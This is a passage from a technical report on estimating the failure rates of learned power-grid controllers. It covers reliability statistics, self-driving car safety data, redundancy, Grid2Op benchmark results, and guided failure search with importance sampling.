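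Conservative Bayesian inference can make use of such a belief. The assessor commits only to a probability θ that the system contains no fault capable of causing the failure, and the method fills in everything else in the least favourable way. After t₀ clean hours, the probability of surviving another t hours is at least the smallest value, over all failure rates λ, of

[θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λ(t₀ + t))] / [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λt₀)]

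With θ = 0.5, the system has at least an 83% chance of lasting as long again, compared with 50% under the pessimistic belief above, and at least a 60% chance of lasting ten times as long. Almost all of this improvement comes from θ. An assessor might defend a θ of 50% for a short program with a machine-checked proof. It is hard to see what would justify that value for a large neural network, other than a proof covering every input the network might receive.

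Cheap computing has made more difference to how much testing is practical. Butler and Finelli noted that their argument has an exception, because a system that makes decisions infrequently can be tested on many years' worth of them in a short time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that handles one input an hour needs 32. They set this exception aside because flight controls make decisions frequently, and because checking whether an answer was right can take longer than producing it.

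A grid controller that acts every five minutes makes only 36 billion decisions in three billion hours. If simulating each decision takes a tenth of a second, the test takes 114 years on one processor, or about six weeks on a thousand. Testers can simulate fewer decisions by concentrating on dangerous cases. The amount of computation therefore does not by itself prevent testing such a controller to a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, although it seemed to in 1993.

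However, these hours are simulated. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that once very long tests become feasible, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results are correct. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a real mechanism that would make the controller fail once in a million hours. That possibility alone contributes 10⁻⁸ per hour to the expected failure rate, which is ten times the target, and further simulation will not reduce it.

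### Self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, is the best-known application of this arithmetic to AI. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

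Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% below the human one, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. If it were 5% below, the fleet would need 215 billion miles. The human death rate has also fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles, and it might fall further before the test ended. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

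A decade later, Waymo has nearly driven that distance, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on comparable streets, a reduction of 95%. This implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. If the human benchmark is right, Waymo's rate is probably no more than about a seventh of the human rate, even allowing for chance.

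An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, examined about 50 million of those miles and also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. The overall crash rate was 68% lower, though it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

All of this is consistent with the RAND calculation, which required 275 million miles without a death. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026), Waymo still lacks the miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Its demonstrated results concern injuries, which are far more common. Kalra and Paddock had expected this to be feasible because 3.9 million miles without an injury would match the human rate for reported injuries.

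Waymo also collected most of its evidence by deploying its cars, and its fleet now exceeds 4,000 cars. A crash usually harms a few people, and the rest of the fleet keeps driving. But a transmission operator has only one grid, and its first serious failure may black out a region.

### Retraining and distribution shift

The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test and afterwards. Even in ordinary software, a repair can violate this assumption by introducing a fault worse than the one it removed, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to regain confidence except another long run without failures. With conventional code, engineers can at least confine a change to one module and argue that the rest behaves as before. Retraining a neural network typically changes weights throughout it, so its behaviour may shift in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining.

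If the hours count only for the current version, an operator who retrains once a year accumulates at most 8,760 of them. The best bound from service experience is then 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ failures an hour, or one every four months. With monthly retraining, it is one every ten days. Counting only the current version's hours is too strict if successive versions are very similar, because some of the earlier evidence should carry over. But there is no generally accepted way to calculate how much. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar problem in conventional software, where there was no convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

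The other assumption is that test hours resemble service hours. When they do not, the difference is a distribution shift. Let ε be the share of service hours with conditions that the test left out. Then

service failure rate = (1 − ε) × (rate in tested conditions) + ε × (rate in untested conditions)

Suppose the untested conditions arise for one hour in ten years, and the controller fails in 1% of such hours. Even if it never fails in the tested conditions, its failure rate in service is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the 10⁻⁹ target. An operator who knows nothing about how the controller behaves in untested conditions has to assume it will fail in them, and can claim 10⁻⁹ only if those conditions arise for less than one hour in 114,000 years.

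Weather can stay similar for long stretches, so consecutive hours of testing also provide less evidence than the same number of independent hours. A 14-month trial covers about 10,000 hours but only one or two winters, and it may include no ice storms.

The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Freezing the controller preserves its test record, but the grid keeps changing. If a grid lost controllable sources as quickly as forecasters expect in the Netherlands, it would change noticeably even during the 3.4 years of testing needed for 10⁻⁴. Retraining keeps the controller up to date but discards part of the record.

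Experience with self-driving cars offers some reassurance that a safety record can carry over to new conditions. Waymo (2026) reports that its record held up as it added airports and reached 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, whose road layouts and traffic differ from those of its earlier cities. But the company chose where and when to expand, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in the data drove only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand. Grid operators have less choice over the conditions their controllers face, because they cannot prevent heat waves.

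### Redundancy and common-cause failure

Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by combining less reliable parts. If two channels can each do the job alone, and each fails in one hour out of 10,000, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

An operator could test each channel to a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ in 3.4 years, but could multiply the two rates to claim 10⁻⁸ for the pair only if the channels fail independently. If 1% of each channel's failures have a common cause that also disables the other, the pair fails about 10⁻⁶ of the time, a hundred times more often than claimed.

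Independence is often a reasonable assumption for hardware wearing out in separate cabinets with separate power supplies, but it is a much weaker one for design errors. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers hoped to get around this by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and letting the programs vote, a technique called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the idea with 27 separately written programs. According to Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million inputs, and the average program failed on 0.07% of them. If failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on at most about 170 inputs. The actual number was much greater, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

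Two programs may fail together more often than independence predicts because their programmers made the same mistakes or, less obviously, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails at random on 1% of the hard inputs and never on the rest. Each then fails on one input in 10,000. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ of inputs, which is again a hundred times the rate independence would give, even though the programs have no connection with each other.

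Littlewood and Strigini cite several experiments in which combining different programs improved reliability, but by less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. How much less is hard to measure. Butler and Finelli imagined three programs that each fail 10⁻⁴ times an hour and share errors at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour. A year of testing would most likely show no shared errors. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour for the majority vote, which is more than 300 times too low. To learn the rate of joint failures, they would have to test the whole system for as long as if it were a single program.

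Separately trained controllers have further reasons to fail together. If they learned in the same simulator, they share its errors, and starting from different random weights does not help. They may also share a reward, a set of training scenarios and, once in service, the same sensors. They are also likely to struggle with the same inputs. For example, a grid in a storm with several lines already out is difficult to run and rare in all of their training data. Using different simulators and training methods should reduce the number of shared failures, but an operator could not assume that none remained.

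Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes renewed interest in the technique because language models have made extra versions of ordinary programs cheap to write. Cost was one of the two old objections. The other was dependence between the versions, which may be worse if they all come from the same model.

Pairing a complex channel with a very simple one looks more promising. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design in which the second channel is simple enough that it may have no faults at all. Whether it has a fault does not depend on the input, so hard inputs cannot create the dependence described above. If the complex channel fails on 10⁻⁴ of demands and there is a 1% probability that the simple one is faulty, the pair fails on at most about 10⁻⁶ of demands, provided that the assessor's doubts about the two channels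 are independent. A learned controller could be the complex channel and a fallback controller the simple one, with most of the assurance coming from the fallback.

### Is the old system the fairer standard?

Defenders of learned control can reply that nobody demonstrated these failure rates for the systems already in use. Britain's aviation authority certified the A320 airliner, which depends on flight-critical software, although the authority's head of avionics admitted in *Design for validation* that it could not fully verify that software. The aviation industry's software guidance deliberately set no numerical failure rate, because its drafters did not trust any available method of estimating one. Control-room operators are also allowed to work without first demonstrating 342,000 years free of serious mistakes.

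This reply is right about the history, but regulators accepted conventional software on other grounds, which may not apply to a learned controller. Littlewood and Strigini list simple designs, small changes to trusted predecessors, and the separation of safety functions from everything else. Engineers can also read conventional code and trace why it acts as it does. A neural network that replaces an operator's judgement is complex, new and hard to read. When regulators did set numerical requirements, they sometimes limited how much a plant could depend on its software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it was, so plants needed other protection as well.

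There is also disagreement about whether the old practice of certifying software without quantifying its reliability was sound. Littlewood and Strigini complained that some people defended the practice by citing their work, which they had meant as a criticism of it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that quantification is possible in at least some cases, and that engineers who only follow a standard in those cases may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

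A comparative standard requires only that the new controller be no worse than the system it replaces. This can be much easier to meet, since the existing system's failure rate may be far above 10⁻⁹, but showing it can still take decades of testing. If the existing system causes a major blackout once every 30 years, the rule of three requires 90 years without one to show that the new controller is no worse. An operator willing to accept up to twice the old rate, because they expect the controller to be better, would still need 45 years.

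Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers works well because people crash often enough to provide a benchmark and the self-driving fleet is large enough for a lower crash rate to be measurable. A grid operator could compare frequent events such as overloads within months, but fewer overloads would not necessarily mean fewer large blackouts.

"No worse" can also be ambiguous. Littlewood and Strigini describe a new alarm system that misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. Whether it reduces risk depends on how people respond to the alarms, and the comparison is easy only if the new system behaves almost exactly like the old one. A learned controller is attractive because it would do things that operators do not do now. It might prevent ten blackouts that operators would have allowed, but cause one that no operator would have caused. That would greatly reduce the number of blackouts,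 but an operator would also want to know how large the new blackout was.

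## Simulated grids: how learned controllers perform and where they collapse

Researchers can study a controller's failures directly in a simulator, where it can black out a grid thousands of times without harming anyone. For transmission grids they mostly use Grid2Op, RTE's simulator. The results depend heavily on the size of the grid and on which faults the simulation includes. The best standard controller seems to run a small simulated grid for years between collapses, but larger grids collapse within days under standard controllers.

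### How a simulated step works

Grid2Op simulates most of what a control room does. According to its PyPI download page, *Grid2Op*, a user can change generators' output, disconnect customers, carry out maintenance or alter the topology. Demand and generation follow synthetic time series from a companion program, ChroniX2Grid.

Each five-minute step in *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) begins with chance events, such as a storm that disconnects a line. The controller then acts. Next, the simulator starts any scheduled maintenance and solves the equations for alternating-current power flow to find the new state of the grid. If the grid has collapsed, the scenario ends. Otherwise the simulator disconnects any line that has been over its limit for more than three steps in a row (two in *RL2Grid*).

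The rule about overloaded lines makes cascades possible. In the earlier example of three lines carrying 240 MW, if one line failed, the controller would have about 15 minutes to reduce the load on the other two before the simulator disconnected both and the scenario ended. Its earlier decisions may limit its options, because equipment it has just switched stays locked for a while.

### The L2RPN contests

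RTE and its partners have run the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) contests since 2019, most of them on Grid2Op. Entrants submit a trained agent (a controller together with any rules built around it), and the organisers run it on test scenarios.

According to Omnes and colleagues, the 2020 contests gave −100 for an immediate blackout and 0 for the result of an agent that did nothing. Completing the scenario earned 80, and an agent could gain up to 20 more by keeping operating costs low. Survival therefore counted for most of the score, but savings could make up for a collapse. If the final score is an average over ten scenarios, an agent that completes all ten at the highest cost gets 80, while one that completes nine at the lowest cost and scores 0 in the tenth gets 90.

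The leading entries combined learning with other methods from the start. According to Zetto and colleagues' history of the contests, the top agent of 2019 learned partly by imitation. A leading agent of 2020 acted only when the grid became hazardous, then picked a target topology and reached it through a series of simpler switching actions. The top approach in 2022 was a tree search modelled on AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by learning which sequences of moves to examine. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) credits this agent to Dorfer and colleagues. In a 2023 remake of the same contest, the leading agent combined a standard learning algorithm with hand-written rules.

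Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, observe that successful agents typically depart from pure reinforcement learning. Many choose from a short list of actions that their designers selected beforehand through long simulations. Many also simulate several candidate actions before choosing one. Simulating actions first makes agents perform better in contests than they would in service, because the contest uses the same grid model to test candidate actions and to calculate their actual outcomes. On a real grid, the model would be slightly wrong, and an action that looked safe in simulation might not be.

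### What forced outages revealed

RTE held two contests in 2020. The main difference was that in the second, an "opponent" program disconnected a line without warning once a day, at a random time, for four hours. It picked from ten lines, all of which the agents had already encountered through scheduled maintenance, and more often picked those carrying more current than usual. Omnes and colleagues then ran each of four top agents under the conditions of both contests, on a grid about a third the size of a standard 118-substation test network.

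| Agent | Contest it came from | Score without outages | Score with outages | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | with outages | 71.2 | 61.1 | 14% |
| binbinchen | with outages | 64.0 | 52.4 | 18% |
| lujixiang | with outages | 73.7 | 45.0 | 39% |
| zenghsh3 | without outages | 58.2 | 19.1 | 67% |
| Simple rule that reconnects lines | none | 25.8 | 10.8 | 58% |

The agent zenghsh3, built for the contest without outages, ranked among the best under those conditions but lost two-thirds of its score when outages were added. Its absolute performance probably fell more steeply than its score, because zero is defined as the score of an agent that does nothing, and that agent presumably also does worse when lines keep failing.

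The evidence that training with outages makes agents robust is thin, because only one strong agent came from the contest without outages, and different teams built the four agents. Omnes and colleagues noted the same limitation. The agent called lujixiang also lost 39% of its score despite coming from the contest with outages. Without outages it had the highest score of all, even though it failed one of the scenarios, because it was better at reducing energy losses, which made up for the failure in the average.

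The contest with outages still tested only the outages that the opponent happened to choose. Omnes and colleagues therefore devised a second measure, closer to the N-1 criterion. At every step they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and recorded a stability score S, which was 1 if nothing overloaded and 0 otherwise. They sorted the ten results from worst to best and added them up with weights:

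N-1 score = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + w₁₀S₁₀, where wⱼ = exp(−λ(j − 1)/9)

They set λ so that the worst fifth of the lines carried 95% of the total weight. With ten lines, each weight is about 22% of the one before. A grid that can safely lose any one of the ten lines gets the full score. If one loss would cause an overload, the score drops to 22% of the maximum, and if two would, it drops to 5%. This is stricter than counting safe lines, which would still give 90% to a grid with one dangerous line. It is also a little more informative than scoring only the worst line, which gives the same result for one dangerous line as for five.

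Under the new score, rl_agnet was clearly the best agent. For each of the ten lines, it reduced the chance that losing the line would cause an overload, compared with a simple rule that only reconnects lines. The agents binbinchen and lujixiang did about as well as that rule, even though their contest scores had been four or five times higher. In some scenarios with heavy demand, no agent kept the grid secure for long.

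Omnes and colleagues think that binbinchen and lujixiang relied on repairing the damage after an outage, which the N-1 score does not capture because it measures the grid before the agent can respond. Relying on repair is not necessarily a flaw, since remedies available after a loss also count under European rules. But an operator who relied on such an agent would need it to respond correctly within minutes every time a line failed at a bad moment, which would make the controller itself a critical component of the grid.

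The test set was also small, with 24 scenarios of a week each. By the rule of three, an agent that completed all of them would have shown only that it collapses less often than about once every eight weeks under those conditions.

### Larger grids and longer runs

*RL2Grid* tested standard algorithms on four grids in month-long scenarios, with and without two hand-written rules. The idle rule lets the controller act only when a line exceeds 95% of its capacity. The recovery rule does the same, but also restores the original topology, one substation at a time, once the danger has passed. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy, performed best on most grids.

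| Grid | Outages | PPO alone | PPO with idle rule | PPO with recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations | maintenance and random | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations | maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations with batteries | maintenance and random | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The figures are survival rates for topology actions. To compare them with the failure rates of the previous section, suppose that collapses occur at a constant rate and that x of them would be expected per scenario. The average share of a scenario that the controller survives is then

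(1 − e^(−x)) / x

A survival rate of 0.99 gives an x of about 0.02, or one collapse every 50 months (three to eight years, allowing for rounding). A survival rate of 0.28 gives an x of about 3.4, or one collapse every eight or nine days.

The second of these would be unusable. The first is impressive for a program that learned by trial and error, but it still amounts to roughly 3 × 10⁻⁵ collapses an hour, which is too frequent for even the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508. It also comes from the smallest grid, with no unexpected outages.

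Random outages do not fully explain the difference, because the 118-substation grid without them was, if anything, harder. No algorithm kept it running for more than 19% of a month. Controllers did no better when they adjusted generator output instead of topology. PPO's survival rate was then 17% on the smallest grid and 25% on the 118-substation grid with batteries.

Much of the success on the small grid came from the hand-written rules. DQN, an older algorithm that estimates the value of each possible action, survived 7% of a month by itself and 86% with the idle rule. This rule is to leave a healthy grid alone, and it contains almost no other knowledge of power engineering. A controller without it has to learn this from experience, while its unnecessary switching keeps ending the scenarios early.

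Marchesini and colleagues offer these results as a starting point for research, and several of their choices probably kept the figures low. They used general-purpose algorithms rather than the contest winners, whose custom inputs and action lists do not fit the standard tasks. They stopped every training run after 48 hours, which disadvantaged the versions with rules because those run more slowly. The controllers also chose from only 50 topology actions, the best performers in a 72-hour ranking by simulation. That was 50 out of 209 on the 14-substation grid but 50 out of 73,328 on the largest, where the right remedy for a particular overload may not have been on the list.

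### Adding safety constraints

One remedy is to train the controller with explicit constraints. *RL2Grid* includes two of the kind described earlier, each with a cost and a budget. The first assigns a cost to any unmet demand or separated part of the network, and its budget is zero. The second counts lines that are overloaded, or disconnected because of overloads, over the whole scenario. Marchesini and colleagues trained a version of PPO that handles the constraint with a multiplier λ.

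The constrained controllers performed worse than the unconstrained ones. They overloaded lines more severely and could not run even the 14-substation grid. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the task too hard to learn. The first constraint may have failed for a more specific reason. Its budget is zero and every collapse has a positive cost, so the average cost exceeds the budget if even one training scenario ends in collapse. The algorithm then keeps raising λ until the penalty overwhelms the reward. At that point, the controller has little to learn from, because nearly everything it tries early in training ends badly.

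*MARL2Grid-TR* repeated the experiment and tested the trained controllers on two years of data from the 14-substation grid. PPO survived 0.38 of a scenario without constraints, 0.04 with the first constraint and 0.01 with the second. An agent that did nothing survived 0.18. Some of the constrained controllers kept violations low during training, but a survival rate of 0.01 means that the grid lasted only about seven hours, so there was little time for overloads to occur.

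These failures involve one way of training a controller to be safe, and they provide little evidence about methods that enforce safety from outside the controller. A safety filter blocks dangerous actions while the controller runs and does not require the controller to have learned the constraint.

### Several controllers on one grid

Real transmission networks have many operators, each responsible for a region. *MARL2Grid-TR* reproduces this by dividing the grid into zones with strong internal connections and giving each zone its own learned agent. The 118-substation grid has eleven zones. By default, each agent observes only its own substations and some data about the lines to its neighbours. All the agents share one reward.

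On the 14-substation grid, dividing control among several agents helped with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. MAPPO survived 0.79 of a scenario over the two years of test data, about twice as much as a single PPO controller that saw the whole grid. QPLEX, another multi-agent method, survived only 0.04, compared with 0.18 for an agent that did nothing, so its actions made the grid fail sooner.

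The idle rule, which had helped so much in *RL2Grid*, reduced average survival during training to about 0.2 here. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues attribute this to a lack of practice, because the agents have to discover combinations of actions across several zones but the rule let them act only when the grid was already in trouble. Whatever the reason, a safeguard that works with one controller may not work with several, so it has to be tested with several.

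On the 118-substation grid, MAPPO failed to control the topology at all. The paper gives four reasons:

- Useful sequences of actions are extremely rare when a single substation has tens of thousands of arrangements.
- An action that relieves lines in one zone often overloads distant lines in another, which did not happen on the small grid.
- Penalties for overloads arrive late and apply to everyone, so an agent can hardly tell which of its actions caused them.
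- Some early mistakes are irreversible, because switched equipment stays locked and overloaded lines soon disconnect.

The second of these is the most worrying for operators, because an agent can improve every measurement it receives while making the whole grid less secure. Neither the agent nor its region's operator would detect this from local data.

Results were better when the agents adjusted generators, renewable output and batteries. On the 118-substation grid, the survival rate was 0.67 for a single PPO controller and 0.58 for MAPPO, compared with 0.29 for doing nothing and 0.34 for a rule that only reconnects lines. PPO achieved 0.25 with similar actions in *RL2Grid*, but most of the difference could come from scenario length, because the scenarios on this grid last a month in *RL2Grid* and a week in *MARL2Grid-TR*. Under the constant-rate assumption, both PPO figures correspond to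 one collapse every seven or eight days. The two experiments also differ in other ways.

Survival rates can mislead in other ways. The usual rate, the share of time steps survived, is 90% both for an agent that collapses nine-tenths of the way through every scenario and for one that completes nine scenarios out of ten and fails immediately in the tenth. The second agent is much better, because it completes 90% of the scenarios and the first completes none. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) reports both the share of steps survived and the share of scenarios completed, on scenarios kept out of training. It compares ten ways of presenting the 14-substation grid to a neural network, with five training runs for each. For one of the ten, only three of the five runs succeeded, and the published average covers those three. This is reasonable for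 judging how good a successful agent can be, but an operator who plans to retrain once a month would also want to know how often training fails.

### What the collapses have in common

A survival rate shows when a grid collapsed but not why. In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna and colleagues (2024) gathered about 40,000 data points from scenarios in which three agents failed on the grid of the 2022 contest, and found that the failures fell into five clusters. They then trained a classifier to predict in advance whether the grid would survive, and it was correct in 87% of cases.

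If failures form a few recognisable types, engineers can work on each type separately and could conceivably build a warning system. But 87% accuracy is much less useful when failures are rare. Suppose one hour in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier is wrong about 13% of both safe and dangerous hours. It would raise about 1,500 false alarms for each real danger it caught. The data also come from agents that failed often enough to supply thousands of examples, and a much better agent might fail in entirely different ways.

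### Stronger agents in 2026

The agent that Dogoulis and Cordy published in April 2026 does much better than plain PPO. It does nothing until the most heavily loaded line passes a threshold. Then a neural network predicts, for each permitted action a, how heavily loaded the worst line would be one step later. The agent keeps the actions with the lowest predicted risk, 64 of them on the 14-substation grid and 512 on a 36-substation one. It scores each by

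score(a) = preference(a) − (β/τ) × predicted risk(a)

where the preference comes from a policy trained with PPO, and β and τ set how much weight the prediction gets. A higher score makes an action more likely.

On the 14-substation grid, this agent survived an average of 2,017 steps, a full simulated week, while plain PPO survived 1,679. On the 36-substation grid, with about 67,000 possible actions, it earned 24% more reward than PPO. On the 118-substation grid, it survived up to 284% more steps than PPO and made decisions about 2.5 times as fast as an agent adapted from a 2023 contest winner. That older agent works only on the grid for which its designers built its action list, and moving it to another would mean repeating a search that takes a great deal of computation.

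So learned controllers can do better than *RL2Grid*'s low scores on large grids suggest. But keeping the smallest grid running for a full week is weak evidence about rare failures, since even a hundred different weeks without a collapse would be consistent with one collapse every 33 weeks.

Dogoulis and Cordy also compared their agent with an exhaustive method that needs no learned policy. It simulates every available action one step ahead and picks the best. The two performed equally well on the 14-substation grid. On the 36-substation grid, the learned agent was about 200 times faster, taking 0.9 milliseconds per step instead of 184, but it reached only 94.6% of the exhaustive method's reward.

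A control room may not need that speed, since the controller acts once every five minutes and 184 milliseconds is a tiny part of that. Checking every action against the loss of each of the grid's 59 lines would take about 60 times as long, or 11 seconds on average. But difficult moments may take far longer, and real networks are much larger, so exhaustive search would eventually become too slow. Dogoulis and Cordy's approach suggests a compromise, in which a learned system proposes a few hundred actions and a conventional simulation checks each one against the contingency list. Operators could then judge the final action by the simulation's results and would depend on the learned system mainly for good suggestions.

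### Failures that the simulator leaves out

Every collapse in these studies came from changing demand, scheduled maintenance, line outages or overloads that lasted too long, all of which the simulator's designers had included. *MARL2Grid-TR* acknowledges that the simulator omits fast transients, which are the rapid swings in voltage and power after a disturbance. It also omits the detailed behaviour of protection relays and of inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. The fastest stages of a real cascade consist largely of these omitted effects. A controller might therefore choose a topology that looks safe in Grid2Op because every flow is within limits, but in which a real grid would become unstable within seconds of a fault.

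Outages in the simulator are also milder than the worst real ones. The opponent in the 2020 contest removed one line at a time, so no agent faced two lines failing from a common cause. *RL2Grid* draws its outages at random, and Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues recommend instead using exhaustive checks or opponents designed to attack the controller being tested. In the standard tasks, the controller reads the simulated grid's actual state, so it never has to cope with a faulty sensor.

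Some omissions make the simulator too harsh. In *RL2Grid*, a line that stays overloaded for more than two steps disconnects, whereas real operators would do everything they could to prevent it from overheating. Others give the controller unrealistic options, since real operators cannot connect every piece of equipment to every busbar. The simulated grids are also small. RTE and its peers run networks with hundreds or thousands of buses, and so far survival rates have fallen steeply between grids with 14 substations and grids with 36.

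Scenarios in both benchmarks end at the first unmet demand, so the results don't measure how large a blackout would have been. A controller could therefore raise its survival rate and still increase the expected damage.

A collapse in simulation is more informative than a success because engineers can examine the specific sequence of events that led to it and decide whether the same thing could happen on a real grid. Successful runs only let them estimate a failure rate for the modelled conditions, however many hours the simulation covers.

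Better simulators would cover more conditions, and Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues suggest that after simulation, the controller run alongside human operators for a period without acting. But even the faults that Grid2Op can already represent are too many to cover by random sampling. The 118-substation grid has 186 lines, so 17,205 different pairs could fail together. Whether a given pair causes a collapse may depend on the hour, the weather and what the controller did a few minutes earlier. A controller could pass thousands of random scenarios without being tested on a pair whose failure it can't handle.

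## Searching for failures that ordinary testing misses

A tester can look for failures where they seem most likely instead of sampling scenarios at random. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind study, distinguishes two tasks. Failure search looks for a single failure, which engineers can examine and repair. Risk estimation measures how often failures would happen in service. Estimation usually takes much more testing because it has to account for every way the controller might fail, while a search can stop at the first failure.

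### Listing contingencies

Grid engineers already search systematically for failures by simulating every loss on a contingency list. This works well for the 186 single line outages on the 118-substation test grid, but there are also 17,205 possible pairs of lines and 1,055,240 triples. If one simulation takes a tenth of a second, checking the single outages takes 19 seconds, the pairs half an hour and the triples more than a day. The results hold only for the present state of the grid, which changes every few minutes.

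Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, searched a model of the Polish grid for combinations of outages that would black out at least 5% of demand. They first adjusted the grid to meet the N-1 criterion, and they counted only combinations in which every outage is necessary for the blackout. The model has 2,896 lines and transformers, which gives 4.2 million pairs and about 4 billion triples. An exhaustive check found 540 dangerous pairs, about one in 7,800. Their search algorithm, Random Chemistry, led to the same figure without trying every pair, and to an estimate of about 64,000 dangerous triples.

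The estimate comes from how often the search repeats itself. If there are N dangerous combinations and the search is equally likely to find each of them, the expected number of different ones after i finds is

N × [1 − (1 − 1/N)^i]

If N = 540, the first 540 finds would include about 341 different pairs and 199 repeats. A larger share of repeats would suggest fewer pairs remain undiscovered. Rezaei and colleagues used a more flexible curve because it fitted their results better, presumably because some combinations are easier to find than others.

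Combining these results with the probability of each outage gave the total risk of large blackouts at least 100 times faster than random sampling. It also showed where to spend money, since halving the outage probability of three lines would reduce the risk by a third. However, the calculation assumes that the initial outages are independent, which leaves out common-cause failures. It also doesn't include a learned controller, whose response to each outage would affect which combinations are dangerous. Engineers would therefore have to repeat the search each time they retrained the controller.

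### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on dangerous cases and still recover the true failure rate. Suppose condition x occurs with probability p(x) in service, but the tester selects it with probability q(x). After n tests, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × c(xᵢ)

where c(xᵢ) is 1 if the controller failed in test i and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is a weight that corrects for having tested some conditions too often. On average, the estimate equals the true failure rate for any choice of q that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing.

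For example, suppose storms affect one hour in 1,000, and a controller fails in 1% of storm hours and never in calm ones. Its true failure rate is 10⁻⁵ an hour. A random test of 10,000 hours has a 90% chance of containing no failures. If the tester makes half of those hours stormy, the controller will fail in about 50 of them. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/10,000 = 10⁻⁵, with a standard deviation of about 14%. Random testing would need five million hours to be equally precise.

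Now suppose the controller also fails in one calm hour in 100,000, for a reason nobody thought of. The true rate is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The 5,000 calm hours in the test have a 95% chance of containing no such failure, and the estimate then stays near 10⁻⁵. In the other 5% of cases, a single calm failure with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 2 × 10⁻⁴. The average over many repetitions would be correct, but a tester who runs the test once will probably report about half the true rate, and the small spread among the storm results will make that figure look reliable.

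So the method depends on knowing roughly where the failures are. Uesato and colleagues tried to learn this from data.

### Learning from weaker agents

One experiment used a simulated humanoid that has to stand without falling, starting each episode in a random posture. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the agent needed for training.

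A network that predicts falls would tell the tester which postures to try, but it needs many examples of falls to learn from, and the finished agent provides hardly any. Uesato and colleagues got them from earlier versions of the agent, which had fallen far more often. Their method had three steps:

1. They took the records already collected during training, which showed each starting posture, how far training had progressed and whether the agent fell.
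2. They trained a network on these records to predict the probability of a fall.
3. They drew a batch of ordinary starting postures, ran the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new batches until it fell.

Every posture came from the same distribution as in normal operation, so any fall they found could also have happened outside the test. They repeated the experiment with a simulated racing car that had to avoid hitting walls.

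| Task | Random episodes | Guided episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Find one fall (humanoid) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Find one crash (car) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Estimate the fall rate to within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Estimate the crash rate to within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 |

The first two rows give the expected number of episodes for the median of five agents, and the last two give the number needed for 95% confidence. For the humanoid, guidance reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,000, but reduced the number needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 34. The search could focus on the most dangerous postures, while the estimate also had to cover postures that looked fairly safe. The estimate used importance sampling, with q(x) proportional to p(x) times the square root of the predicted risk.

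Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. Under random testing, 36 did not fall during the evaluation, so an engineer could only have picked one of those 36 at random. Guided testing identified the weaker ones, and the agent chosen using its results was more than three times as reliable.

The method assumes that strong agents fail in the same ways as weak ones. In the ideal case, the probability of failure is a product

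f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

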